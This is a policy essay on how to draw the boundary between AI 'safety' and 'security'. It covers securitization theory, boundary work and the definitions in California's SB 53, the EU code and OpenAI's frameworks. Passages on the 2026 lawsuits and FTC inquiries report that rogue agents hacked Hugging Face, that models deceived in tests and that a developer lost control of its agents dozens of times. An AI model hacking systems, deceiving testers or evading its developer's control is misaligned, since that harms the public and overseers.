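Supporters of one broad agenda argue that content harms and catastrophic harms share causes. A language model can produce both hate speech and instructions for a bomb because of the text it learned from. Many technical methods, such as those for inspecting a model's inner workings or making it harder to manipulate, also apply to both kinds of harm. An offensive picture doesn't make an epidemic more likely, but the failure that let a model draw it may also let the model give dangerous instructions. This partly answers the objection that such a picture gives no warning of an epidemic.

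On the second purpose, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities. The first chooses projects and consults experts purely by how much harm they could prevent, the second considers only future catastrophes, and the third considers only engineering methods. They argue that the second and third communities would sometimes pass over a better project because it fell outside their boundary. They also worry that a narrow definition lets companies talk about safety while resisting effective regulation, a practice known as "safety-washing". They recommend, among other things, shared conferences and an end to separate "ethics" and "safety" teams at AI companies.

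They address the worry that work on catastrophes would lose priority in a broad field. They argue that it would lose only its automatic priority, because a community that chooses by merit will still put it first if it prevents more harm than the alternatives. They suspect that it doesn't prevent more harm, so their argument will not reassure readers who think it does.

The reply also depends on the community choosing by merit, and fear of bad press may stop a real institute from doing so. Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare an ideal version of the broad field with restricted versions, so their argument is stronger as a guide for a conscientious funder than as a prediction of what a government would do with a broad mandate.

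They also admit in a footnote that safety research usually assumes the outcome it tries to prevent is harmful. Few people would dispute that about a bioweapon, but many might about contested content such as the cartoon that mocks a religious minority. Harding and Kirk-Giannini count demeaning portrayals as social harms, but their definition presupposes that judgement, so it gives someone who disagrees no reason to accept it.

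### From present harms to institutions

The argument so far is about what the field should include. The political argument is that work on present harms will build support and institutions that can later deal with more serious ones. Kasirzadeh sets out most of the steps in this argument in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*.

The first argument for one broad agenda is that existing harms are easier to prove than catastrophic risks. When a chatbot gives someone dangerous medical advice, the victim can testify, there is a record of the conversation, and courts already handle injury claims. Nobody has to estimate the probability of extinction first. Kasirzadeh points out that legislators can write rules against failures they can observe, and that societies which never agree about extinction can still agree that self-driving cars should obey speed limits. Surveys can test whether voters also care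 more about such harms.

An agenda that covers present harms can also attract allies. Kasirzadeh expects experts in software security, ethics and safety engineering to join a coalition that recognises their work, and she and Gyevnar suggest that including more people could bring more funding. Parents and consumer groups are also likely to join. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* criticises the existential-risk community for raising the alarm before it had built a broad coalition, and expresses doubt that protests with heavily qualified demands about future superintelligence can attract many people.

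The allies then help to create institutions. Kasirzadeh proposes a confidential database of AI incidents, like aviation's database of near misses, and independent bodies that audit models and publish warnings. She thinks visible short-term benefits can "legitimize and sustain" long-term investment against existential risk. Brauner and Chan, two AI researchers, similarly argued in *Time* that dealing with current problems could help prevent extinction. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that extinction by a rogue AI is extremely unlikely, but that work on pressing problems would reduce the risk anyway.

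Kasirzadeh anticipates the objection that repairs to today's systems will not scale up to superintelligence. She answers that early aircraft inspections developed into today's strict airworthiness rules over decades of learning from failures, though she grants that AI poses fundamentally different challenges. The most important difference here is probably how much harm each failure does. The aviation industry could learn from crashes because each one killed a limited number of people and left the industry time to change, but a society may not get to learn from a series of engineered epidemics.

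Allies may also leave. A parents' group that campaigns for age checks on chatbots has no particular reason to stay and support a bill on pathogen screening, and it may prefer to use its influence elsewhere. The argument therefore depends on cases in which people who organised around an everyday harm went on to deal with a graver one.

### The lawsuits and inquiries of 2026

In June 2026 Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* says the company sold ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks. The alleged harms include self-harm, violence, addiction and the collection of children's data. The state had already opened a criminal investigation after prosecutors read conversations between ChatGPT and a gunman who killed two people at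 Florida State University.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They filed separately but used the same outside lawyers and many identical passages. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026) reports that the states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading" protections for young users and wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

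Besides harm to children, the October complaints raise concerns about "rogue" agents, AI programs that commit computer crimes or deceive their users (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). In July, agents running on OpenAI's experimental models had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Iowa added a separate count about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. Idaho's complaint put "lost loved ones" in the same sentence as "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse", according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

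The order of events fits the political argument quite well. Florida's announcement in June concerned children, violence and deception. The Hugging Face attack followed a month later, and by October eight states had included loss of control in suits that otherwise resembled Florida's. A legal theory and willing officials were already in place when an incident involving the graver risk occurred.

The broad meaning of "safety" seems to have helped the states, whose main charge is that OpenAI called its products safe when they were not. Bernard and Hendrix report that the complaints treat several things as parts of one misleading public image, including the app's age rating and an unfulfilled pledge to devote more of the company's computing power to safety research. Because OpenAI had used the word "safety" for all of this, lawyers could present the rating and the pledge as the same kind of deception.

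These are allegations, and the suits test only part of the broad agenda. Most of the everyday harms they allege are ones that hardly anyone defends, such as coaching a teenager towards suicide. The suits support Nelson's claim that young people's mental health can attract both parties, but they don't show that bias or offensive images would do the same. Republican officials might well not have joined a complaint about those.

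The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, is a less clear example. It subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic on the same day as the eight state suits, as part of a probe that began in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each subpoena ran to more than 50 pages and asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). Less than two weeks later, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives (Curi, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

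The FTC's legal power comes from consumer protection, but everyday harms were not its only motive. The agency had earlier demanded records from OpenAI and others about the effects of chatbots on children's mental health. Curi connects the more recent subpoenas with a series of incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests. Yang, in *美FTC被曝加大对Anthropic、OpenAI等AI巨头调查力度* ("FTC said to step up its investigation of AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI"), relays a New York Post report that the investigation began before the Hugging Face attack and that news of the attack sped it up. Much of the urgency therefore seems to have come from the hacking.

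### Whether consumer law can reach catastrophic risk

The main objection to this use of the 2026 cases is that they may not help governments deal with weapons or loss of control. Consumer law is usually used after the fact, to decide whether a company misled or injured people. To find out whether a model helps someone make a pathogen, a government needs biologists, secure laboratories and access to the model before its release. Bernard and Hendrix list harms ranging from suicide to bad tax advice and hacking, but not biological weapons.

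In the precedent for the state suits, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, agreed in August to an $18 billion settlement and stronger protections for children, according to Fortune. The settlement was a large gain for child safety, but it didn't give any state a team that could test an AI model. Penalties are also a much weaker deterrent when a disaster would cost more than any company could pay.

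Supporters of the broad agenda can reply that investigative powers carry over from one kind of harm to another. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, tried this on 16 November, when he sued OpenAI over the July Hugging Face attack and similar incidents, as Barmann (2026) reported in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on ordinary laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. Bonta argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment. He says the company admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In October, OpenAI had said it had found nothing close to the July attack.

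This is the best evidence for the reply, since a state used general powers to investigate loss of control without waiting for a new AI law. It is weaker evidence for bundling, because California built its case around the cyberattack and did not need a campaign about children and chatbots to bring it. In California and the eight other states, loss of control also reached the courts only after agents had attacked a real company, whereas the purpose of preventing bioweapons is to act before any attack.

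The FTC may be gaining some lasting expertise. According to Yang, an official said existing law was sufficient, and the agency's technology office was hiring for the investigation, though it had earlier dismissed some of the technical staff recruited under the previous chair. Andrew Ferguson, the current chair, also co-leads the Super Intelligence Force, a new federal body that has ordered AI companies to report incidents immediately and fix their causes. The order resembles part of Kasirzadeh's proposal, but the force announced it after an incident involving Anthropic and government systems, not after complaints about chatbots.

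An agency can also use the same powers against people who work on catastrophic risk. Yang reports that the FTC's investigation extended to METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities. An agency with a broad consumer mandate may see such a group as a source of expertise or as another target.

California's experience also shows that a subpoena may produce little. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoena with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. A court could order the company to hand over more, but the state would still need people who could tell from those records whether the safeguards work.

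## The case for calling catastrophic risk a security matter

Governments already employ people who can judge whether a weapons safeguard works, mostly in defence ministries, intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories. Supporters of the third position want to call catastrophic risk from AI a security matter and have these people handle it, leaving contested content rules to companies, courts and ordinary regulators. They choose the word "security" partly because it comes with ministries, budgets and secrecy laws, which a newly invented name would not.

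*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes several proposals of this kind. Hendrycks and colleagues would secure the computing hardware behind advanced AI, protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and build technical barriers to misuse. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" plan would slow the spread of dangerous systems partly by restricting access to hardware. A government could do all of this without deciding what a chatbot may joke about. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks*, which grew out of meetings with Aguirre's Future of Life Institute, also presents AI as a global security matter, covering biology, cyberattack, nuclear weapons and military use.

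Parties that fight over content moderation still vote together for defence budgets, so a programme against AI-assisted bioweapons may keep political support more easily if it is grouped with defence programmes rather than with rules on offensive images.

### How an issue becomes a security issue

In the 1990s a group of scholars in Copenhagen studied what changes when someone calls a problem a security problem. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the fullest account in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, which Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) summarises. They examined securitization, the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies exceptional measures, rather than how dangerous the issue is. Traffic accidents kill many more people each year than terrorists do, yet governments treat road deaths as routine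 and have used terrorism to justify wars and mass surveillance.

Securitization begins when a "securitizing actor", usually someone in authority such as a minister, declares that something valuable faces destruction. This "referent object" is often the state, but it can also be an economy, a religious community or an ecosystem, as long as people accept that it has a right to survive. The declaration is only a "securitizing move" until an audience, which may be the public or a political elite, accepts it. The government can then take exceptional measures, such as acting in secret, suspending rights or using force.

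The idea that speaking can be an act comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who pointed out that a couple marry by saying "I do" at their wedding. Wæver, in *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), argued that an official who says "security" similarly claims a special right to use any means necessary. This claim can fail, as it did for the communist governments of Eastern Europe in 1989. They had long blocked unwanted change by treating it as a threat to the state, but this stopped working when their own elites no longer believed in them.

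The political scientist Thierry Balzacq thought this comparison with a wedding vow made the audience too passive. In 2005 he argued that a security claim succeeds by persuasion, so the result depends on what listeners already fear, on the circumstances and on how much power each side has. He also distinguished the moral support of the public from the formal support of a body that can authorise action, such as a parliament. A security claim about AI can win one without the other. Voters may agree that an engineered epidemic would be a disaster while their legislature funds nothing, or a committee may approve tests that are kept secret from voters.

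### A pathogen and a cartoon

Suppose the head of an intelligence agency tells legislators that a new model could help a small group engineer a contagious virus. The referent object (what is under threat) is the whole population, and no party disputes its right to survive. Legislators may doubt that an attack is likely, but they will accept that it would be the most serious kind of threat. They can also see why the agency wants measures such as classified tests and the power to delay the model's release.

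The claim may be easier to accept because few people have experience that contradicts it. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) argues that abstract threats meet little resistance for this reason, whereas familiar commercial AI is harder to present as a security threat. A warning about engineered viruses could therefore persuade people who would dismiss a warning about the chatbot they use for homework.

Suppose a minister makes the same kind of claim about a chatbot's cartoon mocking a religious minority. The cartoon insults people but doesn't threaten the survival of the state or the population. The minister could say that it threatens the minority's identity, since the Copenhagen scholars allowed religious communities as referent objects. But other groups can make the same claim for themselves. Wæver warned that neo-Nazis might say they were only defending the security of their own society. Each side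 would convince its own audience but not a common one, and the exceptional measure would be censorship.

Kamala Harris asked in London whether everyday harms were not also "existential", in effect proposing individual people as referent objects. Wæver had objected to this approach in 1995, arguing that if every threat to a person's welfare, identity or freedom is a security problem, "security" becomes another word for everything good and loses its content. His objection closely resembles the argument that a broad label dilutes "safety".

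Joining the two harms could weaken the claim about the virus, because legislators who hear officials describe a picture as a threat to survival may discount the next warning. They may also suspect that the virus is a pretext for controlling speech. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, voiced a similar suspicion when he renamed the American institute in 2025. *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) quotes his complaint about "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security". The institute had worked on both weapons and discrimination, so his remark fits the prediction that joining the two harms invites this suspicion. But he also wanted fewer rules for AI companies, and he directed the charge at "national security", the label that is supposed to avoid such suspicion.

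Sexual images of children do terrible harm without threatening a country's survival, and legislatures ban them through ordinary criminal law. The House also passed the Take It Down Act as ordinary legislation, almost unanimously. Parties can evidently agree on a measure without calling its subject a security threat, which weakens one of the main reasons for choosing the security label.

### Managing a risk instead of fighting a threat

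A government can take bioweapons very seriously without treating them as an emergency. Corry (2012), in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, distinguished threats, which cause harm directly, from risks, which are conditions that make harm possible. A group preparing a virus is a threat, while an AI model that anyone can question about viruses, in a country where no one checks orders for synthetic DNA, is a risk. Corry argued that turning an issue into a question of risk, which he called "riskification", leads to long-term precaution.

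In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) used a version of this distinction to compare three ways Americans talk about AI. People who speak of a threat want to defend against it, if necessary in secret and without the usual limits. People who speak of a risk want safety margins and a system that can withstand failure. People who treat AI as ordinary politics weigh it against other things they want. For the virus, the threat approach might mean seizing a model, and the risk approach testing every advanced model before release. In ordinary politics, legislators would weigh the cost of those tests against the benefits of faster medical research.

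The study covered 25 texts and statements from government bodies, technical organisations and the press, using 30 codes for subjects such as "regulation" and "adversary", and counted how often pairs of codes occurred together. "Regulation" occurred with "risk" 66 times, with "threat" seven times and with "adversary" once. "Militarization" occurred with "adversary" 18 times and never with "catastrophic". "Catastrophic" occurred with "regulation" 19 times. In this small sample, then, military language appeared with talk of enemies, and talk of catastrophe with regulation. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mostly used the language of risk, and a State Department statement from 2024 used neither approach.

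Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that risk management allows more lasting and cooperative policies than a focus on threats. Their counts support a narrower claim about which kinds of language occur together, and don't show which kind won more votes or money.

Risk language has dangers of its own, partly because a risk can be distant and uncertain. *Existential security* (Hobson and Corry, 2023) warns that adding such risks to security policy could widen it far beyond what anyone wanted. Hobson and Corry's example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "Vulnerable World Hypothesis", which they think leads towards global surveillance and policing people before they have done anything. They also fear that a powerful state could present its own interests as those of humanity.

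Wæver preferred to take issues out of security altogether, an aim he summed up as "less security, more politics!" He used the environment as a test case. Calling pollution a security problem could mobilise people and move it up a government's agenda, but he thought the label would also encourage centralised state solutions and a search for foreign enemies. People might then overlook the damage they were doing themselves. He added that security policy traditionally deals with opponents who intend harm, whereas most environmental damage is unintended.

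If he is right, the security label suits some catastrophic AI risks better than others. Security agencies expect opponents like a terrorist with a pathogen, but no enemy plans the attack when a company loses control of its own agents, as California says OpenAI did. An agency looking for foreign adversaries might miss a danger in a domestic laboratory.

Other scholars think Wæver undervalued security. According to Critical Legal Thinking, some of his critics want governments to securitize climate change because normal politics has not mobilised enough resources. Nyman's *What is the value of security?* describes a wider debate over how far security is a good thing. Supporters of the security label for AI can make a similar argument about time, since a legislature may spend years on a bill while new models appear every few months.

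Lene Hansen, who works in the Copenhagen tradition herself, raised a different problem, which is that a theory about the declarations of powerful people may overlook people in danger who have no voice. The woman in Harris's speech whose partner threatens her with deepfakes has no ministry to speak for her, and a government that looked only at security threats would probably not notice her.

### What three governments mean by "safety" and "security"

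The label can also mean different things in different countries. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) compared official AI policy texts from 2023 to 2025 in the European Union, the United States and China. The texts included the EU's AI Act, Biden's executive order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative.

They moved a window of 15 words or fixed phrases along the texts and recorded which terms appeared in it together. They scored each pair with normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which compares how often two terms share a window with how often they would do so by chance:

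NPMI(x, y) = log₂[P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))] ÷ −log₂ P(x, y)

P(x) is the share of windows that contain the term x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y. The score is 0 if the terms appear together as often as chance would predict and 1 if they always appear together. Guo and Zhang then linked associated terms into a network for each government.

They took two measures from each network. Degree centrality is the share of other terms that a term is linked to, and they used it to identify what a government regards as the problem. Eigenvector centrality gives a term more weight if the terms it is linked to are well connected, and they used it to identify the government's main tools.

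| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest degree centrality | "High risk" (0.367) | "Risk" (0.388) | *Anquan*, "safety" or "security" (0.286) |
| Highest eigenvector centrality | "Conformity assessment" (0.455) | "Education" (0.437) | "Generative synthesis", meaning AI-made content (0.484) |
| Closest to "safety" or *anquan* (NPMI) | "Health" (0.517), "security" (0.319) | "Robustness" (0.383), "reliability" (0.342) | "Stability" (0.242), "evaluation" (0.226) |

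Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States treats it as a system to make reliable, and China treats it as infrastructure that the state must keep stable. They think international agreements on "AI safety" may therefore hide the fact that each government is regulating something different.

The Chinese result is the biggest problem for the third position. *Anquan* means both safety and security, and the best-connected terms in the Chinese network concern content and its labelling. A government can clearly make content control part of security. The communist governments Wæver described also stretched "security" to cover dissent. Supporters can reply that a democracy would keep its security agencies away from speech, but that protection would come from legal limits on the agencies rather than from the word "security".

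The American texts also mixed the subjects. "Bias" had links to as many terms as "safety" (a score of 0.286 for each), while in the European texts "bias" scored 0.041. This fits the broad mandate the American institute received in 2023.

Some of the findings are based on very few occurrences of a word. A word that occurs once falls into 15 windows, and in the American texts "robustness" and "reliability" each fall into 15. The claim that Americans think of safety as an engineering property therefore depends heavily on two words that each appeared once. The European link between "safety" and "health" is much firmer, since "safety" appeared in 715 of the 975 windows that contained "health". The Chinese link between "safety" and "stability" comes from about nine uses of "stability".

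Guo and Zhang acknowledge that written policy may differ from what officials do. They describe AI as already securitized in all three places, but certificates and rules for schools or banks are closer to Corry's risk management than to emergency powers. They did not study how audiences responded, so the comparison can't show whether "security" wins more support than "safety".

### Predicted gains and costs

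The arguments for and against the security label lead to predictions that the record of governments can test.

| If governments call catastrophic risk "security" | Evidence against the prediction |
|---|---|
| They act sooner | Tests and laws arrive no faster than under "safety" |
| They spend more on it | Budgets for testing models stay flat or fall |
| Parties agree more | Votes on the work still split by party |
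| They publish less | Institutes release as many results and methods as before |
| Ministers and agencies gain power | Legislatures and courts keep the same control |
| Rivalry between states grows | Rival governments still share warnings and test results |
| They neglect rights | Work on bias and privacy keeps its staff, there or elsewhere |

Buzan, whom Wæver quotes, credited national security with "enormous power as an instrument of social and political mobilization". But *Politics for the day after tomorrow* (2012) examined global debates about climate change and found that apocalyptic images rarely led to exceptional measures and mostly supported routine risk management. If AI follows the same pattern, the security label will bring less urgency than its supporters hope for and less abuse of power than Wæver feared.

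Secrecy is probably the most likely drawback. *High vs. Low AGI* points out that security agencies can classify information and restrict who takes part in a programme. There are good reasons not to publish a test that shows how to make a pathogen. But if the test is kept secret, outside scientists can't check whether it was sound, and the public can't tell a justified restriction from a false alarm. Legislators who don't see the results also have to rely on the ministers who do.

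Rights could suffer even if nobody decided to neglect them. An agency set up to stop attacks has little reason to count wrongful arrests caused by biased facial recognition. Carvão and colleagues describe the security approach as measurable but potentially narrow. Its supporters accept this because they expect other agencies to protect rights, but those agencies also need money and staff.

Rivalry between states could undermine the purpose of the security label. When one state takes precautions, others can't tell whether it is preparing to defend itself or to attack, so they arm themselves and everyone ends up less secure. An epidemic would cross borders whatever the label, but a government that sees its rival as the main threat has little reason to warn it about a dangerous model.

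Rivalry also gives opponents of regulation an argument. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), policymakers who equate leadership in AI with national security create a "nearly irresistible argument" against meaningful regulation, because any rule that slows a company down seems to help the enemy. Amazon told the US government in 2025 that open markets and technological dynamism would serve national security best. Supporters of the security label might accept some secrecy to prevent an epidemic, but they would gain nothing if "security" became the reason to release models without testing them.

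## Who draws the line between the two, and where

A government that asks its security agencies to prevent AI-assisted bioweapons, and leaves offensive images to someone else, needs a rule for separating catastrophic harms from content harms. So does anyone who wants to give them separate names. Bioweapons and offensive images are easy to classify, but many harms fall between them, and the people who propose a rule usually gain or lose something depending on where it draws the line.

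### Boundary work

In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, the sociologist Gieryn (1983) studied how scientists describe their field to the public when money, jobs or independence are at stake. They contrast science with something they say is not science, which he called "boundary work". They do this to expand into areas that others hold, to expel rivals or to protect their autonomy, and he gave a historical example of each.

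John Tyndall, who lectured at the Royal Institution in London, wanted to expand the authority and resources of science. Victorian scientists had few jobs and little public money. The clergy had more authority over questions about nature, and many people credited steam engines and telegraphs to practical engineers who knew no theory. Tyndall described science as useful and based on facts when he argued against the clergy. He also supported a proposal to test prayer by having the nation pray for the patients of one hospital and comparing death rates before and after, though nobody carried it out. When he argued against the engineers, he described science as theoretical and worth pursuing for its own sake. These descriptions conflict, but science does have both sides, and Tyndall chose whichever one helped him at the time.

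In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, anatomists wanted to expel a rival, George Combe, from science. Combe and other phrenologists claimed to read a person's character from the bumps on the skull, and until about 1820 much of the public accepted them as scientists. The anatomists and their allies accused Combe of having religious ambitions, relying on popular opinion and keeping his theories too vague to test. When one critic's measurements contradicted him, Combe answered that phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one. Edinburgh University refused him a chair, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science would not let him form a phrenological section. Psychologists later adopted some of phrenology's ideas without admitting phrenologists to their field.

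Gieryn's example of scientists defending their autonomy is a 1982 report by a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences. The Reagan administration feared that the Soviet Union was exploiting American research, and the Defense Department had just blocked about 150 of the 626 papers at an optics conference. The panel drew a sharp border between basic and applied science, and argued that the government should leave basic research at universities alone because it had contributed very little to the leaks. But the panel blurred that border when it asked for more money for basic research, which it said was essential to American military technology.

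### What each camp stands to gain

Arguments about the meaning of "AI safety" are also boundary work, meaning that they help decide who belongs to the field. When Kamala Harris counted wrongful arrests and misleading content as AI safety, she gave people who study bias a claim on jobs and funding at the new US AI Safety Institute. A narrower meaning would reserve both for people who study weapons and loss of control.

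Roytburg and Miller describe the argument each camp uses to weaken the other's claim. AI ethics researchers often make the "distraction argument" that worrying about unlikely catastrophes takes talent, funding and attention away from people whom AI already harms. The "scoping argument" against AI ethics is that calls for justice or inclusion are too vague for an engineer to build into a model. The anatomists made a similar objection to Combe. Only the tactics are alike, though, because researchers who study bias publish measurements that others can check.

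The experts whom the European Commission appointed to write the safety chapter of its code of practice for the most advanced models took an approach rather like that of the American panel of 1982. In a statement of their own, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they asked the Commission to apply the strictest duties only to risks at the frontier of AI capability, which they assumed would affect about 5 to 15 companies. They also asked it to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people and the whole team for the AI Act to 200. They had a good practical reason for limiting the strictest duties, because the Act's threshold of computing power might soon cover hundreds of models and no regulator could examine them all closely.

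A line can be right even if the people who draw it benefit from where it falls. Gieryn refused to accuse Tyndall, the anatomists or the panel of bad faith, because what they said about science was partly true. The same applies to "AI safety", since researchers and companies have used the term for both kinds of harm. Checking which harms a proposed line includes is a more useful way to judge it than asking who benefits.

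### Two research communities, but a different border

Roytburg and Miller found that safety and ethics researchers mostly collaborate within their own communities. If the two groups were already separate professions, a government could give each its own subject. But because of how Roytburg and Miller did the study, their finding doesn't settle where the line between the harms should go.

They began with 102,329 conference papers and drew up 114 search terms for safety and 102 for ethics. Many of the 11,831 papers that matched were about something else, so they had a language model read each title and abstract, which left the 6,442 papers in the study. They then scored each paper:

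score = safety terms matched ÷ all safety and ethics terms matched

On a scale from 0 (pure ethics) to 1 (pure safety), 2,874 papers were pure safety, 2,959 were pure ethics and only 609 were mixed.

The study's map of co-authors includes the 4,564 people with at least two papers. Safety researchers did 73.5% of their collaborations with other safety researchers, and ethics researchers did 68.2% of theirs with each other. These figures are consistent with the overall 83.1% of collaborations within a camp only if everyone counted belongs to one of the two camps. The calculation must therefore either omit the people with mixed records, who are half the total, or assign each of them to a camp. Even so, if people in two camps of similar size chose partners at random, only about half of the collaborations would stay within a camp, so the separation is real, at least among the people the study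 could sort.

Other results make the gap look smaller. Roytburg and Miller found that chains of up to five collaborations connected 16.9% of pairs with one author from each camp, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the camp labels at random. But such chains connected only 15.0% of pairs in which both authors worked on ethics, so an ethics researcher was slightly more likely to be linked this way to a safety researcher than to another ethics researcher. Some of the distance between the camps comes from how loosely ethics researchers are connected to each other.

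They also warn that the connection between the fields depends on very few people, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest chains between the fields. The figure was still 52.9% with shuffled labels, so most of that dependence is a feature of the whole network, in which a few prolific authors connect everybody.

The search terms matter most in deciding where to draw the line. "Hate speech", "misinformation" and "content moderation" are on the ethics list, while "safety filters", "guardrails" and "jailbreaking" (tricking a model into breaking its rules) are on the safety list with "AI weaponization". The language model's instructions include, as an example of safety research, a method of making chatbots produce less harmful content. A paper that measures hate speech would therefore tend to count as ethics, and a paper about a filter that blocks hate speech as safety.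 The classification depends more on a paper's method than on the harm it addresses, so it splits work on offensive content between the two categories.

### California: more than 50 people, by one of three routes

Legislators have drawn a much sharper line. In September 2025 California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), part of a database of AI laws, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident, and the model must do at least one of three things:

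- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The law excludes information that anyone could find in much the same form without this kind of AI model, which amounts to a legal test of uplift. It also excludes lawful activity by the federal government. Its main duties fall on developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report critical incidents to the state.

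The engineered virus falls inside this definition, and the cartoon falls outside it on every count. But the definition doesn't depend on severity alone. If a chatbot encouraged 60 teenagers to kill themselves over a year, their deaths would seem to fall outside it because they would not come from one incident. An attack on a hospital's computers by a person using a model would also seem to fall outside, however many patients died, because the definition covers cyberattacks only when a model carries them out largely by itself. It does cover human attackers who get help with weapons.

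The number is a political choice. It was more than 100 people in an earlier draft, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, and more than 50 by the time of a later analysis. An AI accident with 51 victims is no different in kind from one with 49. But a fixed number lets companies know in advance what the law covers, and it gives nobody a reason to argue about jokes or bias. The law firm ZwillGen (2025) notes that other state bills deal with companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions. A legislature can keep these harms apart by passing separate laws, without first defining "AI safety".

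### Europe: four named risks and a longer list

The European Union's AI Act began with a broader idea, defining systemic risk in terms of public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the code of practice that the Commission released in July 2025 as a voluntary way to comply turns this definition into something companies can work with.

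The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires every company that signs it to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale cyberattack and "harmful manipulation", which means distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers. Companies must also look for other systemic risks, and the code lists many examples to consider, including discrimination, privacy, public mental health, hateful or false content and animal welfare. But a risk on this longer list counts as systemic only if it is specific to the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the European market and can spread at scale.

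Most contested content rules would fail the first of these conditions, since a model doesn't need frontier abilities to draw an offensive cartoon. Manipulation is the exception, because a campaign to swing an election with thousands of tailored conversations might meet the definition, though a chatbot that repeats a false rumour wouldn't come close. Parties could well disagree about which campaigns are manipulation and which are persuasion. California left manipulation out of its definition. The two lists are almost the same for weapons and loss of control, and differ most on manipulation, which is the hardest of these subjects politically.

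Europe also draws the line differently once harm has happened. A company that signs the code must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five and a death within ten. It has 15 days to report serious harm to a person's physical or mental health, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Because harm to one person is enough to require a report, European officials will receive reports of harms that companies never had to treat as systemic risks, and these could include harm to a single teenager.

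### Different borders inside one company

OpenAI's plan for extreme risks, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), sets a far higher bar than either government. It counts harm as severe only if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks an ability most closely if it meets five criteria: it could plausibly lead to severe harm, it can be measured, the harm would be severe enough, people could not already cause that harm with existing tools, and the harm would be either immediate or impossible to repair. Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack and AI self-improvement met the criteria.

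OpenAI removed persuasion from its list in April 2025. The company said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for users and its investigations of misuse, and that many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole. Fortune (2025) reported that safety and security experts were divided over the revised framework. Some praised its clearer categories, while others, including former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, had concerns.

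The change gave OpenAI more autonomy. The framework requires the company to hold back a model that reaches a dangerous level of a tracked ability until its safeguards are good enough. For persuasion, the company now had to police its users, but the framework gave it no reason to delay a release. Persuasion also fits the five criteria poorly, because its effects are slow and hard to measure. As in Gieryn's examples, the company's interest and its stated reason could both be genuine.

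European rules then brought persuasion back into OpenAI's policies. In May 2026 the company published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it complies with both SB 53 and the European code. This document uses California's figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion and Europe's four risks, including manipulation. But OpenAI calls its work on manipulation "exploratory" and has set no danger levels for it, though it has for the other three. OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. The company thus has two definitions of an extreme risk. The one in the Preparedness Framework requires thousands of victims and leaves out persuasion, while the newer one requires just over 50 and includes it.

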